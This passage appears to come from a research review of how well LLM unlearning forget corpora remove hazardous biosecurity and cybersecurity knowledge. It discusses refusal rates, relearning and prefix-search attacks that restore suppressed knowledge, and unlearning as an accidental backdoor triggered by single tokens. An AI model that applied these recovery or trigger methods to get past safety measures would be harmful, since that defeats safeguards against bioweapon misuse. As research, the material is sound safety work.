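The prompts explain most of what is in the samples. An "age-appropriate" book for schoolchildren would be expected to compare logs to diaries. "Biosecurity" broadly means defending against biological threats, which includes keeping crop pests and invasive species out of a country, so a scholar of biosecurity could reasonably write about how officials should work with indigenous peoples on whose land a new pest has appeared.

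Each step of the pipeline can also drift further from the subject. A bullet point has to fit its subdomain, and a chapter has to fit its bullet point, but no step checks the finished passage against the original domain. Cutting chapters into passages then removes whatever context connected the text to that domain. The tea passage probably comes from a chapter for children on health in different cultures, which might have made sense in a book about public health.

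Two pieces of evidence count against another possible explanation, that GPT-4o-mini avoided dangerous material because of its safety training. First, the Harry Potter passages are just as general as the others, with no particular characters or events in their openings, although safety training gives a model no reason to avoid describing a duel between wizards. Second, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused only about 11% to 26% of high-risk biology requests. GPT-4o-mini would probably have written something closer to the hazard if prompted to.

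### Relevance to a domain is not hazard

In their one test of corpus content, Zhu and colleagues compared a textbook corpus with each of their other corpora for relevance to the target domain. They drew 5,000 random passages from each corpus, cut every passage to its first 200 words, and paired the textbook passages with those from the other corpora. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2-VL-72B, then picked the more relevant passage in each pair. The textbooks won most of the comparisons, except in cybersecurity, where Qwen2 preferred both the official corpus and the list of keyword facts.

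A corpus could score high on this test without containing any hazardous content. The graders judged how relevant the text was to a domain such as biosecurity, so an essay on biosecurity policy could easily score higher than a virology paper that never uses the word "biosecurity".

Xu and colleagues also measured how far the center of each corpus was from a reference point for the domain, as they did for Harry Potter. In biosecurity, BiForget's text was closest, at 19.05. In cybersecurity, the official corpus was closest, at 11.28, and BiForget came second. They read these results as signs of how well each corpus matches the domain, which is fair, but being harmless would not count against a passage in either the distances or the graders' preferences.

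### What happens when the request is more direct

A developer could replace "biosecurity" with the name of a threat and ask for laboratory procedures instead of a children's book. Many current models would then refuse at least part of the request.

*BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, is the broadest test of this. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 398 are requests for information that a model shouldn't give to the general public, with 249 on the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe and 149 on legitimate research that someone could misuse. The other 144 are harmless, although many are about sensitive subjects such as virology and bioweapons. Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. Individual models refused from 5.6% to 96.4% of the high-risk requests.

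They also tested four leading models twice, some weeks apart.

| Model | High-risk requests refused, first run | Second run, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Three of the four changed by 12 points or more while their names stayed the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes Gemini's change to new refusals in the API, the service through which outside developers use the model. A developer who reran a generation pipeline in July with the same prompts and model name might therefore get a noticeably different corpus. Refusal also remains far from universal. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave Beam a refusal rate of 64.6% on the same 398 prompts, the second highest of 13 models.

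Refusals would thin out a corpus unevenly. Anthropic's models refused both conceptual and highly practical questions more often than other companies' models did. A corpus from most other generators would therefore tend to lose procedures first and keep explanations, which is the same bias that the textbook prompts already have. Marshall and colleagues also found that most models answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, which they don't name. A corpus from such a model could be detailed on that theme and nearly empty on others that matter just as much.

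Strict safeguards can also keep harmless text out of a generated corpus when it is close to hazardous material. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more high-risk requests than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the harmless requests it declined were close to the boundary with hazardous ones.

Even proxy knowledge may now be hard to get from a generator with strong safeguards. The 149 prompts on research open to misuse cover topics such as engineering viruses and measuring how much of a pathogen is present. WMDP's public biology questions cover similar ground, including reconstructing viruses and testing their properties. Publishing these questions is consistent with refusing the prompts, because a short exam question reveals less than a detailed answer. But a forget corpus consists of detailed text, so a developer who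 wanted it to match WMDP's level could run into these refusals.

### Softened answers are harder to find than refusals

Outright refusals do little damage to a forget corpus because they tend to be formulaic, so a developer can find and delete most of them with a simple phrase search. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks and found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited a safety policy. They think this reflects a few standard templates.

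A softened answer is more of a problem. Marshall and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it offers generic or neighboring information instead of what the user requested. That is right for a safety test, because the user didn't get the dangerous part. A generation pipeline, however, would save the same response as a normal forget passage. The passage would be fluent, on topic and full of the hazard's vocabulary, but it would contain none of the hazardous information. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o-mini refused or softened anything.

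*RefusalBench* gives some idea of how common partial answers are. Each of its 47 sets contains three versions of a task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. The versions differ only in the target, which is an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, or one from a tightly regulated microbe or toxin. Across all versions, 52.8% of responses were complete, 29.1% were direct refusals, and 15.8% addressed the task with a caveat but left out important parts. Nine of the 18 leading models often gave such partial answers on the most sensitive version.

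However, the hedging did not reliably indicate danger, since it was somewhat more common for the ordinary human proteins than for the regulated targets, where models more often refused outright. Weidener and colleagues used legitimate research tasks, so their figures may not apply to a request for a chapter on weapons. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that their company sells AI tools for biology and would benefit from fewer refusals, but its author considers the study's design hard to dismiss.

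A company that trains its own models doesn't face the same limits. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release model with the API's biological-content filter off, and the model scored above every human expert on tests of advanced biology and biosecurity. Such a model has enough knowledge to write a far more hazardous corpus than the published ones.

### What people choose not to release

Human caution also limits what forget corpora contain. Li and colleagues chose questions one step removed from the hazard, in a different way in each field. In biology, they included research on making pathogens more transmissible because they consider it a precursor to creating new viruses. In cybersecurity, they broke a cyberweapon into components, such as the part that spreads it and the part that does the damage, and wrote questions about components that are mostly useful for attack. In chemistry, questions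 on the same topic can vary widely in danger, so the team kept its questions near the boundary of what seemed safe.

The WMDP team also immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and outside lawyers assessed the benchmark against US export controls. The team decided against adding material on how an attacker would release a pandemic pathogen. WMDP covers that stage of an attack mainly through the history of past weapons programs.

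The biology forget corpus also has restrictions. The request form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, requires applicants to list their institutions and every collaborator who might see the papers, and forbids them to share the papers with anyone else without permission. All of the papers came from PubMed, so the concern is presumably having them collected in one place. By contrast, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' *Dataset Card for Filter-Bio* puts the biology text they compared with their textbooks under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and share it.

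These precautions make the published corpora a biased sample. A responsible developer who generated a corpus full of real hazards would keep it private, so researchers can study only the generated corpora whose makers considered them safe to release. The mild samples from Zhu and colleagues are therefore evidence about their pipeline, but much weaker evidence about what a language model could write for a developer who kept the output secret.

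### Errors

Generated text can also have less hazardous content than it appears to because some of it is wrong. There seem to be no measurements of how often this happens in a forget corpus for biology or cybersecurity. Zhu and colleagues report no check for factual errors, though they ask for factual accuracy in their prompts for keyword facts but not in their textbook prompts. *BioTIER* doesn't measure errors either, since Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a response contained the requested substance, not whether it was correct or complete.

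The closest figure is Kim and colleagues' estimate that 54% of a corpus written by the target model was material the model had never learned. That corpus was about fictional authors, about whom a model has little information, so the share is probably much lower for cybersecurity or virology.

Models are likely to make the most errors in the details that make a text hazardous, such as the fine points of a rare laboratory technique, because they have read much less about these than about basic topics. They will rarely get wrong what a computer log is, for example, because they have read thousands of explanations. A reader without specialist training would also struggle to notice the errors, just as someone who has never baked bread might not notice that "feed the starter every twelve days" should say "hours", even though following the instruction would ruin the bread.

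Gradient ascent on a mistake of this kind makes the target model less likely to repeat the wrong instruction. It doesn't directly lower the probability of the right instruction, and may even raise it slightly by comparison. Errors may matter less with RMU, which acts on the whole passage.

### The 122 withheld questions

A forget corpus may not need to contain hazardous knowledge, however, because unlearning proxy knowledge may also weaken a model's hazardous knowledge. The best evidence for this is Li and colleagues' test on the 122 biology questions they withheld.

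In the first version of the paper, which used CUT, public and withheld scores also matched for Yi-34B, a larger model than Zephyr-7B. Its score on the public biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. Unlearning with the official corpus thus removed a good deal of knowledge that experts had judged too dangerous to print, which supports the use of proxies.

With only 122 questions, the test can't detect small differences. The margin of error for a true score near 25% is about eight percentage points either way, so the unlearned models could have kept somewhat more of the sensitive knowledge than of the public knowledge. That wouldn't change the overall result, because scores before unlearning were much higher.

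A more serious doubt is whether the corpus contained only proxies. It includes papers that the question writers used, and some of those may be the sources of the 122 withheld questions. Li and colleagues don't say whether any of them are. If so, the models trained directly on text that contained the sensitive answers, and the test would show that unlearning works on material in the corpus, not that it spreads from proxies to hazards.

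Whichever it was, the result is about a corpus of real papers written by virologists for other virologists. Such papers are closely related to the withheld questions, if not directly about them. An essay on participatory governance or a description of tea drinking is much less related. A model that unlearns these texts won't necessarily lose what it knows about dangerous viruses, even if it scores lower on the public questions.

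Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested their corpora on the withheld questions. The test would only require giving 122 multiple-choice questions to models that have already unlearned generated text. If those models scored near chance on the public questions but well above chance on the withheld ones, the generated corpora would be missing the more dangerous knowledge. Because the withheld questions are private, Li and colleagues would have to run the test themselves or share the questions with someone they trust.

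## Why can text with little hazardous content lower hazard scores?

Unlearning the biosecurity textbooks with representation rerouting (RR) lowered Mistral-7B's WMDP biology score from 67.5% to 31.8%. Using the official corpus of real biology papers instead lowered it only about four points more. The only passages printed from those textbooks are about community governance and drinking tea, neither of which is needed to answer a question about reconstructing viruses.

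If those passages are typical, the loss of individual tested facts can't explain the lower score. The method might make the model perform badly on a whole topic, or whenever particular words appear. It might hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. Or hazardous and ordinary biology might depend on the same parts of the network, so that unlearning with mild text also damages the hazardous knowledge. Several of these could be true at once, but a mild corpus is a real safeguard only if it damages the hazardous knowledge itself.

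### Suppressing a whole topic

The original WMDP experiments gave early signs that unlearning affects whole topics. Li and colleagues used CUT, the forerunner of RMU, to lower Zephyr-7B's hazardous biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its introductory virology score also fell, from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its college biology score hardly moved (65.3% to 64.6%). The larger Yi-34B lost most of its virology knowledge too, and its score in introductory computer security fell from 84% to 46%. The damage reached subjects neighboring the hazardous knowledge but covered much less than biology or computing as a whole.

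In those runs the damage spread from specialist papers to introductory knowledge, but the textbook result requires it to spread from harmless text to hazardous knowledge. An appendix to the same paper comes closer to testing this. Li and colleagues built forget corpora for physics, law and economics from openly licensed textbooks, ranging from high-school to graduate level. They split the books into paragraphs and removed most of the equations and exercises. They then used CUT to make Zephyr-7B unlearn each subject and tested it on the matching MMLU exams.

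| Subject to forget | Score on that subject | Related subject to keep | Score on the related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% | 58.6% → 56.6% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% | 58.6% → 50.8% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% | 58.6% → 56.1% |

Physics exams partly test calculation, yet unlearning on prose with hardly any equations or exercises lowered the model's physics score to below chance. A forget corpus apparently doesn't have to contain a procedure to ruin a model's score on questions about that procedure. The law textbooks also lowered the model's score more in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, than in law. These books covered the subjects of the exams, whereas a passage about tea does not.

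A test in *Deep Ignorance* shows more directly what RR does to a topic. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of official forget papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt, as expected if they had only lacked the facts. Models treated with RR (which the paper calls circuit breaking) often failed even with the abstract in the prompt.

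Besides missing facts, such a model can't properly use text about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* counts this as an advantage, since it also stops the model from using hazardous documents that a search tool finds. But it makes WMDP scores harder to interpret, because a model that can't make sense of a biology question will score near chance whether or not it still has the answer. The abstracts came from the forget corpus, though, so RR had probably been trained on many of them, and the test doesn't show how far the impairment spreads to other biology text.

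RR with the textbooks nearly halved Llama-3-8B's hazardous biology score but did little harm to its college biology and medicine scores, so the affected area was fairly narrow. Topic suppression also has to account for this narrowness. It may be able to, because the textbook corpus as a whole probably covers outbreaks and pathogens at length, even if the two printed passages don't.

### Thirty papers may be enough

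A more extreme possibility is that the model learns to react to certain words. The best evidence comes from *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works as well as the whole. Pal, Wang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B unlearn random samples of the official corpora, using RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent.

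| Share of the forget corpus | RMU, biology | RMU, MMLU | NPO, biology | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| All | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |
| Random 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |

A random 5% of the corpus worked about as well as the full corpus. The same was true in cybersecurity, where RMU lowered the score from 44.5% to 26.4% with the full corpus and to 26.7% with 5% of it. More elaborate ways of choosing papers, such as by how well the model seemed to have memorized them, rarely improved on random selection by more than the random samples differed from each other.

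The small samples worked only if the model trained on them repeatedly. With 1% of the biology corpus, RMU needed more than 70 passes over the sample, equivalent to at least 70% of one pass over the full corpus. So RMU still needed a similar amount of training, but the text could be far less varied. Pal and colleagues point out that the usual RMU setup takes only the first 600 biology papers. If the full corpus means those 600, 5% is 30 papers and 1% is six.

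On either reading, a random 5% sample leaves out about 95% of the papers that the question writers used, yet the model still did badly on questions from across the test. Most of the forgotten facts must therefore have been absent from the sample. This makes the textbook result much less strange, because even with real virology papers, the score falls mainly for reasons other than the removal of the facts they contain.

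Pal and colleagues suggest that text with little hazardous content can lower hazard scores because of a small set of words it contains. They had OpenAI's o1 model mark the words in each sample that were most relevant to the hazard. Then they deleted all the other words and ran RMU for 300 passes on the marked ones, kept in their original order. These lists of disconnected terms convey very little science, but they produced most of the drop in the biology score.

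The paper includes two of the passages involved, one about the bacteria that cause urinary infections and the other about viral vectors in vaccines. Models that had unlearned the full corpus, 5% of it, or just the keywords all wrote gibberish when asked to continue either passage. Because the first passage is ordinary clinical medicine, the gibberish there also illustrates topic suppression.

However, the field's vocabulary isn't always enough to lower the score. Zhu and colleagues' lists of keyword facts are full of the field's terms, but RMU with those lists didn't lower Llama-3's biology score, possibly because their runs used at most a few hundred passages and far fewer than 300 repetitions.

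### Harmless questions with the wrong word in them

If an unlearned model reacts to particular words, it should also fail on harmless questions that contain them. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report that a single token from the forget corpus can make an unlearned model misbehave, even in a question asked without hostile intent. They credit earlier work with finding this weakness in RMU and argue that it also affects methods based on NPO.

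One paper compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons a model's training data so that a trigger word later sets off a chosen behavior. In unlearning, the developer installs the backdoor by accident. The forget corpus acts as the poisoned data, its tokens become the triggers, and RMU's random target is the behavior.

Their mathematical argument starts with the activations **z** that a harmless question produces. Adding a forget token shifts them by some amount **ε**. Dang and colleagues assume that the shift is small, random and equally likely in every direction, with variance η. To a first approximation, the change Δ in the model's output then follows a normal distribution:

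$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; \eta\, J^{\top}J\big)$$

Here J is the matrix of slopes that describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in **z**. The output becomes erratic when the shift is large or the slopes are steep. The assumption fits RMU awkwardly, because RMU pushes forget text in one fixed direction. But the measured shifts did center near zero along the two main directions of variation.

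The formula suggests making the slopes gentler as a remedy. Dang and colleagues add a little random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning, so the model learns to give the same output despite small shifts. This made the models much more robust to stray forget tokens and left their forgetting about as strong as before. That is some evidence that word reactions don't fully explain low hazard scores, because if the scores were low only because single words set off a collapse, preventing the collapse should have raised them. But a WMDP question may contain five or six such words, and noise that protects against one might not protect against them all.

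The effect also seems to vary between methods. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for overlap between forget and retain questions, inserts forget material into ordinary MMLU questions. RMU models trained on WMDP did poorly on this test, while other methods, applied to three other datasets, were relatively robust. The difference could come from either the method or the dataset, since both changed. Another BLUR test used a model that had forgotten TOFU's invented authors through gradient ascent. Combining a forget question with a harmless one lowered the model's score on the harmless one only from 0.323 to 0.308.

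Most evaluations would not detect any of this, because they test hazardous knowledge and all other knowledge in separate questions. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, argues that many share properties that can make them overstate progress.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model can suppress a topic or react to particular words without losing any knowledge. One way to check for loss is to train the model a little more on text that doesn't contain the forgotten knowledge. If the knowledge returns, it must have been in the weights all along.

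Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, did this with three unlearning benchmarks. After further training on public medical articles, an unlearned model gave out harmful knowledge about bioweapons. After training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter, a model recited passages from the novels word for word. The Harry Potter case is more convincing because an encyclopedia article can't teach a model the exact wording of pages it doesn't quote, whereas medical articles might contain some of the biology that the test covers.

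Other experiments remove that doubt by retraining on text further from the hazard. Pal and colleagues trained their NPO models on 600 examples of grade-school arithmetic or news stories, and some of the hazardous knowledge returned. In some settings, such as unlearning biology and then training on arithmetic, models that had unlearned a small sample recovered faster than those that had unlearned the full corpus. A small corpus can therefore match a large one on the test and still give weaker protection.

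Li and colleagues had also noticed the problem. They applied CUT to Mistral-7B and trained it further on cybersecurity text, and the hazard score recovered. In the main text they say they used the retain corpus, which covers subjects such as databases and operating systems, but in the chart's caption they say they used the forget corpus. If the main text is right, ordinary computer science text was enough to bring back knowledge of attacks.

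*Deep Ignorance* has the cleanest comparison because it includes filtered models, which never learned the hazardous material. When RR models and filtered models were trained on WikiText, the RR models quickly regained their hazardous biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. WikiText evidently doesn't teach the answers, so RR must have left the knowledge in the weights. Mistral's score of 31.8% with the textbooks also came from RR. The *Deep Ignorance* runs didn't use a textbook corpus, but it would be surprising if less hazardous text had removed the knowledge more thoroughly.

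An unlearned model's score can recover without retraining. Pal and colleagues searched automatically for strings of text to put before the questions. With these strings, the biology score of the RMU model that had unlearned the full corpus rose from 30.5% to 52.3%, nearly two thirds of the way back to its original score. The score of the model that had unlearned 5% of it rose from 28.0% to 48.7%.

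Li and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer directly from a model's activations. On CUT models, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also attacked Yi-34B with an automatic search like the later one, using one question from each field. The search got an answer out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

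These results are weaker than they look. A linear probe can find an answer only if the model has already computed it. If unlearning garbles the activations in an early layer, the later layers can't compute the answer, even though the weights that would produce it from clean activations are intact. Two questions are also a very small test of an attack, particularly since a stronger version of the search succeeded against RMU.

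It is less clear why harmless text brings the knowledge back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure drives the recovery and that closeness of topic plays only a limited role. That would fit the recoveries after training on arithmetic and WikiText, which have little to do with biology. It also means that quick recovery after training on medical articles doesn't show that their closeness to biology caused it.

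### Does mild text reach the hazard after all?

There is a good argument that unlearning text with little hazardous content can lower hazard scores, because a model uses the same representations for harmless and hazardous answers. It needs representations of viruses, hosts, mutations and infection both to explain a flu vaccine and to answer a question about making a virus more transmissible. Unlearning a textbook chapter on vaccines could damage those representations, and the model would then fail to answer the hazardous question too.

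Several findings support this. Sondej and colleagues found that hazardous sentences and ordinary biology text share many of their strongest activation directions. After unlearning, models did about as badly on the questions the WMDP team withheld as on the public ones. Unlearning with a random 5% of the official corpus also lowers scores on facts that the sample doesn't mention.

Pal and colleagues add evidence from model weights. They blended the weights of a model that had unlearned a small sample with those of a model that had unlearned the full corpus, using different proportions. The hazard score stayed roughly the same for every blend. If the two models had each lost a different collection of facts, a blend would probably have lost each collection less completely. The steady score suggests that both runs had made much the same change.

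Kim and colleagues' experiment with invented authors seems to point the other way, since unlearning some facts about an author did hardly more damage to the author's other facts than to facts about strangers. But facts about an invented person, learned in brief fine-tuning, have little in common beyond a name, whereas virology is a connected subject that appears in thousands of training documents. Kim and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which, unlike RMU and RR, doesn't act directly on the activations that represent shared concepts.

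Damage to shared concepts may also hide knowledge without removing it. Suppose a baker forgets what dough is. He can no longer use any bread recipe, including those he could once have recited. He then relearns what dough is from a leaflet about pizza, and he can use all the recipes again. The leaflet contained no bread recipes, so he must have kept them in memory the whole time.

A language model may behave similarly. Unlearning with mild text would damage the concepts that hazardous and harmless biology share, lowering both the hazard score and performance on introductory virology. The specific facts would remain, and a little training on harmless text would repair the concepts and make the facts usable again. This account fits more of the results than any other single account. It also suggests to developers that training on mild text can probably restore any ability that unlearning with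 mild text removes.

The Llama-3 results are a weak point for this account. Unlearning with the textbooks removed much of the model's hazardous biology knowledge but preserved its college biology and medicine. For the account to hold, the shared concepts would have to be specific to infection and pathogens. A score in introductory virology would help to settle this, but Zhu and colleagues reported separate subject scores only for college biology and college medicine.

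### Training on false biology

Text that uses a field's vocabulary but gets the facts wrong could help separate the field's vocabulary from its content. The nearest published experiment is a side project in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained a model on such text instead of making a model unlearn it. The researchers reasoned that if keeping hazardous biology out of the training data makes a model safer, adding false biology might make it safer still.

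Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the official biology forget corpus in two ways. In the weak version, it changed only material at college level or above, replacing numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and chemicals with wrong ones that a non-expert wouldn't notice. Some of the replacements were invented words. In the strong version, it kept the main subject of each paragraph, such as anthrax, but replaced the information about it with high-school facts about the parts of a cell, so that the text would be close to nonsense.

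The researchers mixed each version of the false papers into the final stage of training for a model whose other data had been filtered with the blocklist. They compared it with the same model trained without the false papers on ordinary questions, under attacks through prompts and activations, and over up to 10,000 steps of further training on the real papers.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a negative result for the false papers, and shows the comparisons in charts without exact scores. On the multiple-choice test, models trained on the false papers were slightly slower to learn the real material during further training. On the other evaluations, the false papers were more likely to raise the hazard score than to lower it. A related attempt to train smaller models to answer harmful requests incompetently was also largely ineffective against jailbreaks.

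The researchers had not expected a rise, because false statements shouldn't teach a model true ones. They suspect the "biology-flavored" text made the model more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting patterns in the test. They also think rewriting each document separately failed to give the model a coherent set of false beliefs.

If familiarity with the language of biology can raise a WMDP score, then unlearning mild text could lower the score by removing that familiarity. This link is plausible but unproven. The filtered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so its score could hardly fall. The weak version also kept basic biology, and the strong version added true facts about cells, so both contained real information that could have helped on some questions. Neither version matched the vocabulary of the original, since one replaced many of the terms and the other removed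 most of them.

Losing the ability to exploit such patterns could lower a model's score considerably, even though that ability has nothing to do with hazardous knowledge. According to *Deep Ignorance*, Llama-3.1-8B scores 89.1% on the 405 biology questions that models can answer from the choices alone and 64.6% on the other 868, or 72.4% overall. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 405 and changed nothing else, its overall score would be about 52%. So even if the model had answered all of those questions by exploiting patterns, losing that ability would lower its score by about 20 points, which isn't enough to bring it close to 30%.

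### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change the hazardous content of a forget corpus while keeping its vocabulary the same. This sentence from the baking paper is useful to a baker:

> We fed the starter every twelve hours and baked each loaf at 250 degrees.

This one uses exactly the same words and is useless:

> We baked the starter every 250 hours and fed each loaf at twelve degrees.

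A research team could take a few hundred passages from the official biology corpus and swap names, quantities and steps within and between them until the procedures no longer work. This would preserve the total count of each word, the length and the style. The experiment wouldn't create new hazardous text, because it starts from proxy knowledge and makes it false.

The team would need two more corpora for comparison. One would contain harmless passages on history, policy and treatment, chosen to match the original's word frequencies as closely as possible. The other would come from an unrelated field such as geology, to measure how much damage unlearning does regardless of the text's subject. A specialist who doesn't know which corpus each passage came from should rate a sample from each, to confirm that the corpora differ in usable content.

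The team should use the same unlearning method on every corpus, with the same number of passages and updates. It should choose the settings on a different subject, so that WMDP scores don't influence them, and stop every run at the same loss of general ability. It should also set aside half of the WMDP questions and remove any passage that answers one of them from the corpora. Scores on those questions would then measure forgetting of facts that the model never saw during unlearning. A version of the questions without technical terms would test whether the model is reacting to vocabulary.

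Afterwards, the team would briefly train every model on harmless text and test it again. The filtered models released with *Deep Ignorance* would be a useful check here. If the harmless text also raises a filtered model's score, it is teaching the answers and not just uncovering them. If *Rethinking Benign Relearning* is right about sentence structure, the retraining text should also include several styles of writing.

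The possible causes predict different results.

| Cause of the lower score | Is the false version as effective as the true one? | Unseen facts | Questions in plain words | After harmless retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost individual facts | No | Small fall | Score stays low | Score stays low |
| The model reacts to certain words | Yes | Large fall | Score recovers | Score probably recovers |
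| Shared concepts are damaged but the facts remain | Yes | Large fall | Score stays low | Score recovers |
| Damage to shared concepts also destroyed the facts | Yes | Large fall | Score stays low | Score stays low |

Only the result in the bottom row would justify using a mild corpus to protect against someone who can retrain the model. That result looks unlikely with RMU or RR, since knowledge has come back even after unlearning with real virology papers. A newer method that does more lasting damage to the weights could produce a different result, so the experiment is worth repeating for each serious candidate.

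The main statistical difficulty is the small size of the test. Half of the biology set is only about 636 questions, and at a score near 30% the sampling error on each model is about 1.8 percentage points. Two models would have to differ by more than about five points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling error, although giving both models the same questions lowers that threshold somewhat. Results also vary with the random seed, so the team would need several runs per corpus. With models of seven or eight billion parameters and a few hundred passages per run, the main cost would be the specialist's time rather than the computation.

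## How can a forget corpus be checked before it is used?

An experiment like that takes many unlearning runs, and a developer would like to judge a corpus before the first one. Researchers have proposed checks that examine only the text and require no unlearning. These measure how relevant a corpus is to its domain, how varied it is, or how much of the domain it covers. A useful check should predict either how much hazardous knowledge a model will lose in unlearning or how much other knowledge it will lose.

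### Relevance

Zhu and colleagues expected corpora closer to the target domain to work better, so they had two language models pick the more relevant passage from pairs. Their unlearning results allow a small test of this expectation. Each model compared the textbooks with the official, keyword and filtered corpora in two subjects, giving six predictions about which corpus would have the higher average utility. Llama-3.3's preferences matched the results five times and Qwen2's three times. But the official cybersecurity corpus has a low average because of one run, in which Mistral lost nearly all its arithmetic ability. Without that run, each model's preferences match four times out of six, compared with an average of three for coin tosses.

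The graders also saw only the first 200 words of each passage. For a typical official cybersecurity passage, that is about 3% of the text and may contain only a title and a table of contents.

Xu and colleagues measure distance instead of using graders. They turn 1,000 passages into vectors that represent meaning, apparently keep those nearest to the domain's keyword (their plots show 200), and measure how far the center of this group is from the keyword. They measure it on a flat map drawn with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbors together but distorts long distances, so a corpus at 40 is not necessarily twice as far away as one at 20. And if the measure uses only the nearest fifth of the sample, a corpus could score well even if most of it were off topic.

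The table lists these distances with the diversity scores and the unlearning results. The last column gives Llama-3-8B's WMDP scores after unlearning, averaged over the three methods that Xu and colleagues tested. Before unlearning, the model scored 71.1% in biology and 47.2% in cybersecurity. The distances come from the paper's main table, and an appendix gives slightly different values for some corpora.

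| Corpus | Distance from keyword (lower is more relevant) | Remote-clique (higher is more diverse) | WMDP score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, official | 44.40 | 0.1365 | 30.9% |
| Biology, textbook | 29.71 | 0.1534 | 50.8% |
| Biology, keyword | 44.07 | 0.1813 | 66.1% |
| Biology, filter | 37.00 | 0.3366 | 62.1% |
| Biology, BiForget | 19.86 | 0.3631 | 26.8% |
| Cybersecurity, official | 9.00 | 0.1690 | 26.4% |
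| Cybersecurity, textbook | 63.43 | 0.1611 | 33.5% |
| Cybersecurity, keyword | 84.30 | 0.2024 | 38.4% |
| Cybersecurity, filter | 57.07 | 0.2710 | 41.6% |
| Cybersecurity, BiForget | 49.37 | 0.3240 | 29.7% |

The official biology corpus nearly ties with the keyword facts for the worst relevance score, yet it made the model forget far more. A developer who chose by distance would have rejected it. Its relevance score was probably poor because virology papers rarely use the word "biosecurity", which could mislead the graders as well.

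Distance still has some value. Without the official corpus, it ranks the other four biology corpora in order of how much they made the model forget. The official corpus is a special case because it contains papers that the test questions were based on. In cybersecurity, distance correctly ranks the official corpus first and BiForget second, but it ranks the filtered text third, even though that text caused the least forgetting.

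Xu and colleagues also report cosine similarity, which compares the vectors directly instead of using the flat map. In cybersecurity, it ranks the five corpora in almost the same order as forgetting does, with only the last two swapped. An order that close would occur by chance about once in 24 tries, so one such match isn't surprising across several measures and two subjects. In biology, the official corpus again comes last, tied with the filtered text.

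On Harry Potter, cosine similarity has the same flaw as the distance. BiForget's generated text scores 0.84 and the novels themselves only 0.58, so text scores higher on this measure too for sounding like its domain.

### Diversity

Remote-clique, which measures diversity as the average distance in meaning between passages, predicts forgetting even less well than relevance does. In biology, the official corpus is the least diverse of the five but lowered the score by 40 points. The filtered text is more than twice as diverse but lowered it by only nine. The rank correlation between diversity and forgetting is 0.1 in biology and −0.2 in cybersecurity. A value of 1 means the two orders agree completely, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated.

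One reason is that irrelevant text makes a corpus more diverse. Suppose that two passages about sourdough are 0.15 apart on average, as are two passages about geology, but a sourdough passage and a geology passage are 0.80 apart. If geology replaces 10% of a sourdough corpus, then 18% of all pairs combine the two subjects, and the average becomes

$$0.82\times 0.15+0.18\times 0.80\approx 0.27$$

The diversity score has nearly doubled, although the corpus has become worse. Filtering by the word "Biology" probably had a similar effect.

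A diversity score should be more informative when the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. Xu and colleagues had a model rephrase the answers in three of TOFU's forget sets, which raised the remote-clique score of the smallest from 0.4354 to 0.5471. They then measured how closely the unlearned model resembled one that had never seen the invented authors. The rephrased sets produced a closer resemblance in all 15 combinations of forget set and unlearning method, though in 11 of them the gain was less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new sets also contained the original answers, so they were larger as well as more varied. Self-BLEU, the older measure of repeated wording, has no better record on hazardous knowledge.

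### Coverage and the trouble with matching words

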